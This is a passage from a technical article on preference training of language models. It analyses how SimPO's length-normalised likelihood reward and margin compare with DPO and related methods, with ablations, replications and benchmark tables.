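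Results from real models fit this account. Yoshida and colleagues searched for LLaMA-7B's most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions, and it was empty for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable response wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer, which leaves little room for rewording. When the researchers fixed the length, the most probable outputs of smaller translation and story models were nearly always fluent, although the search was practical only up to 12 tokens.

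Random errors have the opposite effect. If each word in a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled, samples contain ten errors on average, but the most probable story has none. Low temperatures and top-p sampling reduce these errors, which is one reason decoders favor likely tokens without searching for the most likely text.

The preferred answer in a preference pair is only one of many possible wordings. Suppose a model gives a certain piece of advice 60% of the time, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, and replies "You're welcome." 2% of the time. The stock phrase is then about 33 times as probable as any one wording of the advice, although the model gives the advice 30 times as often. Neither the summed nor the average log-likelihood of a single wording measures how often the model gives the advice, so one has to sample many answers and count those that contain it.

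### Tests on current models

The evidence so far comes mostly from older and smaller models. Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods on the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, using six benchmarks that cover mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction following. They measured sequence probability by summing token log-probabilities rather than averaging them.

Across different questions in one benchmark, more probable answers were usually more often correct, especially for models with post-training. Across repeated answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness centred on zero, and only MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, had a positive mean. The same-question result is the relevant one for preference training, because a preference pair is two answers to the same prompt. Changing a decoder's settings to get more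 probable text also did not reliably improve accuracy.

In their results, beam search with length normalisation consistently produced less probable answers than low-temperature sampling, and often less accurate ones. They used at most three beams, so this is weak evidence about a wider search. Majority voting, which draws several answers and returns the most common final result, did better when all answers counted equally than when more probable answers counted for more. Majority voting may work partly because it counts different wordings of the same result together.

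Likelihood has helped most in mathematics. Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the new version if it makes the whole answer more probable. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500 without any training. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, report that a related sampler with 16 candidates raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 66.8% to 79.2% on 250 MATH500 problems. When they built such a sampler into training, they had to penalize finished candidates for their unwritten tokens so that stopping early would bring no advantage.

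Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that with a realistic amount of compute these samplers do not reach the power distribution and only pick out high-likelihood answers. As a simple baseline, they drew several answers at temperature 0.25 and kept the one with the highest sum or average of token log-probabilities. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

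| Model | One answer at temperature 0.25 | Best by sum | Best by average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 63.1% | 62.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 75.4% | 75.9% | 77.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7% | 43.8% | 43.8% |

The average was clearly better for the base model, slightly better for one instruction-tuned model and no better for the other. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two rules never differed by more than 0.1 points.

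Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution itself, with α = 4. This makes an answer that was ten times as probable as another 10,000 times as probable, which magnifies any advantage short answers have. The Qwen base model began giving answers too short to be useful. The instruction-tuned version reached 78.4% on MATH500, the best result of any method they tried on it. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had already taught the model how long an answer should be.

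### What the average is good for

The best remaining argument for the average is that it allows answers of different lengths to be compared. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) found that in Gemma 2 9B the summed log-likelihood fell with length on every task. The two answers in a preference pair usually differ in length, so ranking them by sum largely reflects which one is shorter. Dividing by length instead measures how well the model predicts each answer's tokens on average. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, normalises answer probabilities for this reason, and the results from exact translation search and from Talwar and colleagues' base model also support dividing by length.

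This is a good argument for using the average as a score, and it doesn't depend on any claim about decoding. But choosing by average can favour long answers, just as choosing by sum favours short ones. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that the average log-probability of reasoning answers rose with their length.

Even a fairer score is not a good thing to maximise. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used mathematics and common-sense questions to test a rule that accepts an answer as correct if its log-probability exceeds a threshold. The rule's accuracy improved as the threshold rose to −2.5, levelled off between −2.5 and −1.0, and then fell because the rule rejected too many correct answers. The paper recommends using probability to filter out poor answers rather than maximising it.

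## How does SimPO make the training reward match the likelihood, and what did it gain?

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, uses the average log-likelihood as the reward, without a reference model. The reward and the average log-likelihood therefore always rank two answers the same way. SimPO models beat DPO models on the paper's chat benchmarks, but the paper's ablations suggest that removing the mismatch explains only part of the gain.

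### The objective

For an answer y with |y| tokens, the reward is

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

Meng and colleagues also subtract a constant γ, the *target reward margin*, from the difference between the two rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. Statisticians use the same kind of constant to model home advantage in sport. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

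In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty. In SimPO it only sets the scale of the rewards, and it is larger (2 to 2.5, against DPO's usual 0.1) because an average over tokens is much smaller than a sum. Dividing γ by β gives the margin in units of average log-likelihood. For the base version of Mistral 7B, β was 2 and γ was 1.6, so the margin was 0.8 per token. The preferred answer meets this margin when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 2.2 times that of the rejected answer. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows past the margin, so γ is only loosely a target.

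In the earlier example, the trained averages were −1.45 for the preferred answer and −2.12 for the rejected one, so with these settings the rewards are −2.90 and −4.24. The difference of 1.34 is less than γ, and the loss is 0.83.

The gradient shows how training responds:

−β × s × [ (1 / |y_w|) ∇ log π(y_w | x) − (1 / |y_l|) ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

where s = σ(γ − r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))

Each ∇ term is the change in the model's parameters that raises an answer's log-likelihood fastest. Training moves against the gradient, which raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight s is above one half until the pair meets the margin, and close to 1 if the policy strongly favors the rejected answer. In the example, s is 0.56, compared with 0.38 under DPO.

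Dividing by length changes how the gradient is distributed. The table shows the factor that multiplies each token's gradient in the example, then the total for the whole answer.

| Method | Per token, preferred (40 tokens) | Per token, rejected (25 tokens) | Total, preferred | Total, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 1.51 | 0.94 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1.6 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

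Only the ratios within a row matter, because common optimisers largely cancel the overall scale. DPO weights every token equally, so a long answer gets more total weight than a short one. SimPO gives both answers the same total weight, so each token in a short answer gets more weight than each token in a long one.

DPO also has a margin, which becomes visible when the reference model's terms in the loss are grouped together. The loss then contains the policy's own difference minus a margin of β [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]. In the example, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 10, so the margin is −1, and DPO requires less improvement on a pair that starts out ranked wrongly. SimPO instead uses the same positive margin for every pair.

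### Earlier rewards built from likelihood

Researchers trained models to rank answers by likelihood before DPO existed. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that the model BART assigned the higher probability to the better of two candidate summaries only 54.8% of the time. They added a ranking loss on length-normalised log-probability, with a larger margin for candidates further apart in rank. Accuracy rose to 79.6%, and the summaries overlapped more with human ones. A model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, so they kept the ordinary fine-tuning loss alongside it.

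Four later methods brought likelihood-based rewards to preference training, and all four also kept a fine-tuning term:

- Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, rank several answers to each prompt, drawn from the model itself, other models or people.
- Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use the summed log-likelihood. When they trained directly on human comparisons of summaries, the model's own summaries kept getting longer and their length never settled.
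- Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), start from DPO and replace the reference model with a uniform distribution, so that its terms cancel. They built the method for machine translation.
- Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, turn the average log-likelihood into a probability p, then into odds, p / (1 − p). Their method combines fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage.

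| Method | Score for an answer | Loss on the comparison | Fine-tuning term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRHF | Average log-likelihood | Size of the error, no margin | On the best answer |
| SLiC-HF | Summed log-likelihood | Shortfall from a fixed margin | On a target answer |
| CPO | Summed log-likelihood | Logistic, as in DPO | On the preferred answer |
| ORPO | Log-odds from the average | Logistic | On the preferred answer |
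| SimPO | Average log-likelihood | Logistic with a fixed margin | None |

SimPO's reward is therefore the same as RRHF's, up to the constant β. SimPO is new in combining that reward with a logistic loss and a margin, and in using no fine-tuning term.

### The experiments and their results

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two ways. In the "Base" setups, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, then ran preference training on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. In the "Instruct" setups, they started from the developers' instruction-tuned models and generated new pairs. Each model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt at temperature 0.8, and PairRM, a small reward model, picked the best and worst.

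The SimPO paper compared SimPO with eight other methods, tuning each separately over four learning rates and the method's own settings. The search ranges allow 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO, which gives SimPO more chances of a lucky result. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, also had 48 combinations and did little better than DPO.

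The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and plain win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent. "Start" is the model before preference training.

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: start | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
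| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat the best of the other methods by 3.6 to 4.8 points in every setup. Its Arena-Hard results were less consistent. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO led DPO by only 1.2 points, and their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO came first with 22.6%, although its lead over SimPO is within the margin of error. CPO's answers were about 50% longer, which may have helped because Arena-Hard's plain score does not correct for length. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length lowered CPO's score from 28.8% to 23.8%.

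The same objection applies to SimPO's largest gain on Arena-Hard, where it beat DPO by 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base with answers that were 25% longer. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But their results include an exception. On Mistral-Instruct, the raw win rate was 34.8% and the length-controlled one was 32.1%. The AlpacaEval 2 gains are better evidence, because they remain after controlling for length.

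Better preference labels mattered at least as much as the choice of method. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct answers with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, DPO's length-controlled score rose from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. Both methods then had a raw win rate of 47.5%, so SimPO's remaining advantage came from winning as often with shorter answers.

The researchers repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, Google's instruction-tuned model. SimPO raised its length-controlled score from 51.1% to 72.4%, while DPO raised it to 67.8%. The two methods were level on Arena-Hard. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, SimPO moved the model from 36th place to 25th. This shows that people liked the result of the training, but the votes don't compare SimPO with DPO because the researchers submitted only their best model.

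### Which parts of the method matter

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's two main components one at a time, and later added the same components to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Version | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
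| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a fixed margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |

SimPO's reward still matches the average log-likelihood perfectly when the margin, γ, is set to zero. On Mistral-Base, this version beats DPO by only 1.7 points, and adding the margin raises the lead to 6.4. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO leads by 4.1 points without the margin and 5.3 with it.

SimPO's performance without length normalisation counts against the idea that matching generation is what helps. This version's reward is the summed log-likelihood, which matches the sampling used for AlpacaEval 2 more closely than the average does, yet it did worse than DPO in both setups, and its models wrote long, repetitive text. CPO, which also uses the sum but was tuned separately, did badly on Mistral-Base too, scoring 9.8%.

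A likely reason is how the sum treats pairs of unequal length. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, the preferred answer's sum is already higher by 100 and the loss is almost zero. If the lengths are reversed, its sum is lower by 100, and the loss stays large until the long answer's tokens become much more probable. Almost all the training signal then comes from pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that the trained model gave the rejected answer a higher average log-likelihood in pairs where the preferred one was shorter.

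Adding length normalisation to DPO brought it within half a point of SimPO on Mistral-Base, even though it kept the reference model and so could still have a ranking mismatch. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change made DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because preferred answers in the original UltraFeedback pairs show a strong length bias, while the answers within each regenerated pair have similar lengths.

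RRHF is another result that is hard to explain, because it trains on the same average log-likelihood as SimPO but scored below DPO in all four setups. Its fine-tuning term may partly explain the low scores. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO on the relabelled Llama-3-Instruct data, SimPO's score fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

They also measured how strongly average log-likelihood rises with answer length on held-out data. The rank correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, the last being close to the value before preference training. DPO's reference model therefore cancels some of the length bias, but less than dividing by length does. The correlation does not reliably predict how long a model's answers are, since DPO's were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter even though its correlation was higher.

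### Savings and side effects

SimPO doesn't use a reference model, which cut training time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with DPO on Llama-3-Base. The memory saving is much smaller than Xu and colleagues' account might suggest, since they describe DPO as needing twice the memory to hold two models. Meng and colleagues say that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if it ran the reference model in a separate pass, but standard implementations did not do this.

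The main side effect was a loss of arithmetic ability. GSM8K is a test of school-level word problems, and SimPO lowered the score in every setup:

| Setup | Start | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% |

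DPO has the same weakness, so dropping the reference model is not the only cause. ORPO mostly avoids it, probably because its fine-tuning term keeps the preferred answers likely. Adding that term to SimPO on the relabelled data raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered chat quality, as described above. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose in all four setups.

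After the relabelled Llama 3 model was released, users complained that it had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues traced much of the decline to the learning rate. On GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt, the released model scored 57.4%, down from 78.5% before training. Halving the learning rate kept the score at 77.0% and still gave two thirds of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Gemma 2's score on the same test did not fall at any of the three learning rates they tried, and they could not explain the difference.

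### When better ranking comes with worse answers

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base with a range of values for γ. As γ grew, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. This suggests that a more accurate likelihood ranking does not always lead to better text.

In SimPO, reward accuracy equals ranking accuracy by average log-likelihood. So the models with the largest margins were the best at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones on held-out pairs, yet they wrote worse answers than models with a moderate margin. Chen and colleagues had already seen win rates fall while ranking accuracy rose in DPO. The mismatch between reward and likelihood could explain that result, but it can't explain this one because SimPO has no such mismatch.

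SimPO's loss can stay the same while the preferred answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. Averages of −1.0 and −1.8 give the same loss as −3.0 and −3.8. In the second case, the preferred answer's typical token probability has dropped from 0.37 to 0.05, and the lost probability has gone to text that appears in neither answer. Meng and colleagues found that larger values of γ lowered the average log-likelihood of preferred answers. They suggest a trade-off between separating the two answers and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, and leave the question to later work.

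Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, found the same rise and fall with a simplified version of SimPO. Their loss is max(0, γ − M), where M is the difference between the two average log-likelihoods. A pair gets full weight until M reaches γ and none after that, which is the limit of SimPO's weighting as β becomes very large. As they raised γ from 0 to 1, the mean margin on the training pairs kept growing, while the win rate peaked and then declined. They call this *overoptimisation*, in which the optimised quantity keeps improving while real quality gets worse.

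With a well-chosen γ, their method performed about as well as SimPO, reaching length-controlled win rates of 51.1% on Llama 3 8B and 66.6% on Gemma 2 9B. By the middle of training, about half the pairs had passed the cut-off and no longer affected the model. There seems to be little benefit in widening the gap on pairs that the model already separates clearly.

The best γ also varied, from 0.3 on Mistral-Instruct to 1.6 on Mistral-Base, and Meng and colleagues list having to tune it by hand as a limitation. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) instead calculates a separate margin for each pair.

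### Missing theory and missing regularisation

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis. DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, whereas SimPO is based on an intuition about generation and supported by good benchmark results.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply part of a derivation. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

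average of r(x, y) + α × entropy of π

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y) / α). Solving for the reward, as in DPO's derivation, gives α log π(y | x) plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels. The result needs no reference model, but it uses the summed log-likelihood and has no margin. Çağatan and Akgün say that length normalisation and γ are practical additions that do not follow from the theory. The derivation therefore justifies dropping the reference model but does not explain these two components, whose removal hurt SimPO in the ablations.

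Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that SimPO's loss has no regularisation to keep the policy near its starting point, and they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. With proper tuning they did not see this happen, which they credit to small learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of large pretrained models. They found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They also note that SimPO does nothing specific for safety or honesty.

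Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy objective in reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on its own answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. They used Pythia models of three sizes on a summarisation task and divided the entropy term by length. At the learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, every model trained with the entropy bonus overoptimised. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its fine-tuned starting point even at much lower rates. They point out that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus rewards making any sampled answer less likely. Each setting had only one training run, but the failures were large.

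They suspect that SimPO avoids this because it trains on a fixed dataset and because γ serves much of the same function as the reference model. As evidence, they show that the reference model's log-likelihood gap stayed within a narrow range while they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, so a constant could replace it. But their plot shows batch averages, which hide differences between individual pairs. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B Instruct varied far too much between pairs for one constant to reproduce.

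## Does the gain come from the match or from something else?

SimPO drops DPO's reference model, divides each log-likelihood by the answer's length, and adds a fixed margin. Only the first change removes the ranking mismatch. Comparisons that test these changes separately suggest that removing the mismatch adds little by itself, and that length normalisation and tuning explain much of SimPO's advantage.

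### Separating the reference model from length normalisation

Leaving the margin aside, the other two changes give four possible methods.

| | Summed log-likelihood | Average log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model kept | DPO (mismatch) | Length-normalised DPO (mismatch) |
| Reference model dropped | SimPO without normalisation (matches the sum) | SimPO (matches the average) |

In Meng and colleagues' ablations, SimPO without length normalisation scored below DPO in both Mistral setups. If matching generation improved the text, this version should have done well, because its reward uses the summed log-likelihood, which also determines how likely the model is to sample a response.

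Length-normalised DPO is the opposite case, because it fixes the length problem and leaves the mismatch in place. Write L for an answer's average log-likelihood under the policy and L_ref for its average under the reference model. The loss is

−log σ( β [L(y_w) − L(y_l)] − β [L_ref(y_w) − L_ref(y_l)] )

The second term is a separate margin for each pair, as in plain DPO. It is now the only difference from SimPO, which uses the constant γ instead. In the earlier example, the reference averages are −1.5 for the preferred answer and −2.0 for the rejected one, so the margin is 2.5 at β = 5.

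The mismatch can appear when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, which makes the margin negative. Suppose the reference model's average log-likelihood is −1.5 for the preferred answer and −1.0 for the rejected one, and training moves these to −1.3 and −1.1. The preferred answer now has the higher reward, but the rejected one still has the higher average log-likelihood.

Subtracting Meng and colleagues' length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores from one another shows what each change was worth, in percentage points.

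| Change | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the reference model, using sums | −3.2 | −7.7 |
| Drop the reference model, using averages and no fixed margin | −4.2 | +9.2 |
| Normalise by length, keeping the reference model | +5.9 | −5.1 |
| Normalise by length, without the reference model | +9.6 | +13.0 |

Dropping the reference model helped in one case out of four, and normalising helped in three. The second row is the paper's closest test of the match alone, since both methods use averages and neither has a fixed margin. Its two results have opposite signs. These ablations are small and cover one model family, so they can't show that the match is useless, but they make it hard to credit the match with SimPO's gains in general.

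### Tülu 3 chose length-normalised DPO

Tülu 3 compares several algorithms, including PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, by using each to train an early version of the model on UltraFeedback. The scores are averages over a set of benchmarks.

| Method | Learning rate | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | – | – | – | 55.7 |
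| SimPO, γ/β = 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
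| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting model, and the developers used it for the final 8B and 70B versions. Both SimPO runs made the model worse. The best option in this major open recipe was therefore a method that keeps the ranking mismatch.

Length-normalised DPO had six runs, SimPO had two and plain DPO had one, which makes the comparison less decisive. The six length-normalised runs average 54.1, which is below the score of the single plain DPO run. Their scores range over 10.5 points, more than twice the gap between the best length-normalised DPO run and the best SimPO run, so SimPO might have done much better with more tuning.

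### What matters once every method gets the same tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods. They trained each one from the same fine-tuned model on the same pairs, and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each.

They found that the most important choice was whether to use a *pairwise* or a *pointwise* loss. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 0. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, however far apart they already are.

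Sorting their Arena-Hard results for Llama 3.1 8B by this choice and by the use of a reference model gives another two-by-two table.

| | Pairwise | Pointwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a reference model | DPO 19.0%, IPO 19.1% | APO-Zero 17.3%, Cal-DPO 15.2%, NCA 15.1% |
| Without a reference model | SimPO 21.5%, ORPO 20.9% | ASFT 13.5% |

ASFT came last, even though it uses the same score as ORPO and that score always agrees with the average log-likelihood. Among the pairwise methods, the two without a reference model led by about two points, but the 95% confidence intervals for DPO and SimPO overlap. All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the grouping were irrelevant, that would happen by chance one time in 70, which is the strongest result possible in a test on eight methods.

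Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Part of the gradient raises or lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't change their ranking. They expect this to matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and their other experiments fit this prediction. On the easy task of summarising Reddit posts, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons and SimPO 91.6%, and only ASFT fell below 90%. There was also no clear difference between the methods when a 3B model was trained on UltraFeedback, a hard task for a model of that size.

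ORPO shows how much the training procedure can matter when the match stays the same. The original single-stage version reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did the fine-tuning in a separate stage first, ORPO reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Both versions ranked answers by average log-likelihood. Someone who compared only the original version with DPO would have concluded that using a reference model adds almost nine points.

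The paper concludes that, after tuning, the other methods perform about as well as DPO or worse. This slightly understates the results for SimPO, which had the best Arena-Hard score on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The reference model seemed to help most when the starting model had seen little fine-tuning data. With only 1% to 5% of the UltraChat examples, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods.

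### Running the original comparison again

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DPO and SimPO as baselines for a method that shortens both answers to the same length. They followed Meng and colleagues' hyperparameter choices, so their results are close to a replication. The last two columns give SimPO's lead over DPO in percentage points.

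| Setup and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | Lead | Lead in the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.9% | 20.0% | +7.1 | +6.4 |
| Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | 11.2% | 16.0% | +4.8 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 16.9% | 28.0% | +11.1 | +3.8 |
| Llama-3-Base, Arena-Hard | 18.6% | 13.5% | −5.1 | +7.5 |

The Mistral results replicated well. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO's lead almost tripled on AlpacaEval 2 but turned into a loss on Arena-Hard. The ranking of the same two trained models therefore depends on the benchmark. This is hard to explain by the match, which is a property of the training loss and is the same on both benchmarks.

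Xiao and colleagues also tested SamPO, which *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduced. SamPO keeps DPO's reference model but computes the reward from a random subset of tokens, so long answers no longer dominate. It raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base from 12.9% to 22.4%, above SimPO's 20.0%. Adding SamPO to SimPO, which already corrects for length, left SimPO's rate almost unchanged at 19.6%. This is good evidence that DPO does poorly on this dataset mostly because of length. SimPO still had a higher raw win rate than DPO with SamPO (18.0% against 15.6%), but its answers were about a third longer.

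### The lead shrinks outside chat benchmarks

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model can improve by learning from pairs in which both answers are weak, and compared DPO with SimPO on this kind of data. In the main recipe, the preferred answer comes from a model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from a sibling half that size, so no judge is used to label the pairs. The model being trained is the 8B fine-tuned model from Tülu 3. DPO averaged 63.4 across the paper's benchmarks and SimPO 62.4. A one-point difference is too small to prove that DPO is better, but SimPO does not have the large lead here that it had on AlpacaEval 2.

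Meng and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. They ran six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness on every model. The averages for DPO and SimPO differ by less than 0.7 points in all four setups, with DPO slightly ahead in three. The large drops in arithmetic lower some of these averages for both methods. The two methods also score similarly on MT-Bench, their third chat benchmark, where SimPO leads by at most 0.3 on a ten-point scale with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

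If better agreement between reward and likelihood improved generation in general, it should help at least somewhat on tasks like these. An advantage that appears mainly in a judge's preference between chat answers looks more like a change of style.

### Is the reference model out of date?

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for dropping the reference model. It argues that a frozen reference model becomes stale during training, making DPO's gradient fade too soon, much like the premature satisfaction Yuan and colleagues describe.

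In one experiment, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane repeated SimPO's standard pipeline with five random seeds per method. On Ministral-3-8B, SimPO scored 51.2% and DPO 48.0%. On a DeepSeek model of similar size, SimPO scored 49.2% and DPO 49.0%. They say these two scores were close because the DeepSeek model already captured most of the preferences after fine-tuning, so the policy stayed close to the reference model and staleness did little harm.

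But these figures are ranking accuracies, which SimPO trains directly and DPO doesn't, so we should expect SimPO to lead even if its text is no better. And 51.2% is barely above chance.

A second experiment tests the staleness explanation. The researchers trained the DeepSeek model on pairs of its own answers to mathematics problems and replaced the reference model with the current policy every K steps.

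| Method | Best ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| DPO, frozen reference model | 50% |
| DPO, new reference model every 2,000 steps | 68% |
| DPO, every 1,000 steps | 71% |
| DPO, every 500 steps | 71% |
| DPO, every 200 steps | 73% |
| SimPO | 75% |

Each replacement of the reference model resets the implicit rewards to zero and restores the full gradient. This recovered 23 of the 25 points while keeping a reference model, so the low accuracy of ordinary DPO here seems to come from a gradient that fades too early. Frequent replacement may instead help by letting the policy move further from its starting point, much as a smaller β would.

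Their results on IFEval are more useful, because a program checks whether each answer follows instructions, with no judge involved.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO with label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 65.1% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.6% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 71.9% | 73.9% | 76.5% |

SimPO scores higher than DPO on all three models, by 1.2 points on average. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane attribute this to removing the reference model, but SimPO also adds length normalisation and a margin. Separating these effects would have required a run of length-normalised DPO.

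The last column is their own variant, which uses *label smoothing*. This treats a small share of the labels, here 5%, as if they were reversed, so that the loss no longer rewards an ever wider margin. It doesn't change the ranking match, yet it added 1.1 points on average, about as much as SimPO's lead over DPO. Most of that gain came from Ministral.

They credit the gain to the finite margin at which the smoothed loss is lowest, but this is doubtful. With their settings, reaching that margin would require the two answers' average log-likelihoods per token to differ by about 30, making the preferred answer's typical token about 10¹³ times as probable as the rejected answer's. Training is unlikely to get close to that. The variant also used a smaller target margin than the SimPO baseline, which may explain part of the difference.

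### Keeping the match and changing the reward's shape

Two other methods, AlphaPO and SimPER, allow a different check. Both build their reward from p, the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is the exponential of its average log-likelihood. AlphaPO's reward is

β × (1 − p^(−α)) / α

As α approaches zero, the reward becomes β log p, which is SimPO's reward. At α = −1, it becomes β(p − 1). SimPER uses p itself, with no β or margin, and its loss for a pair is p(y_l) − p(y_w).

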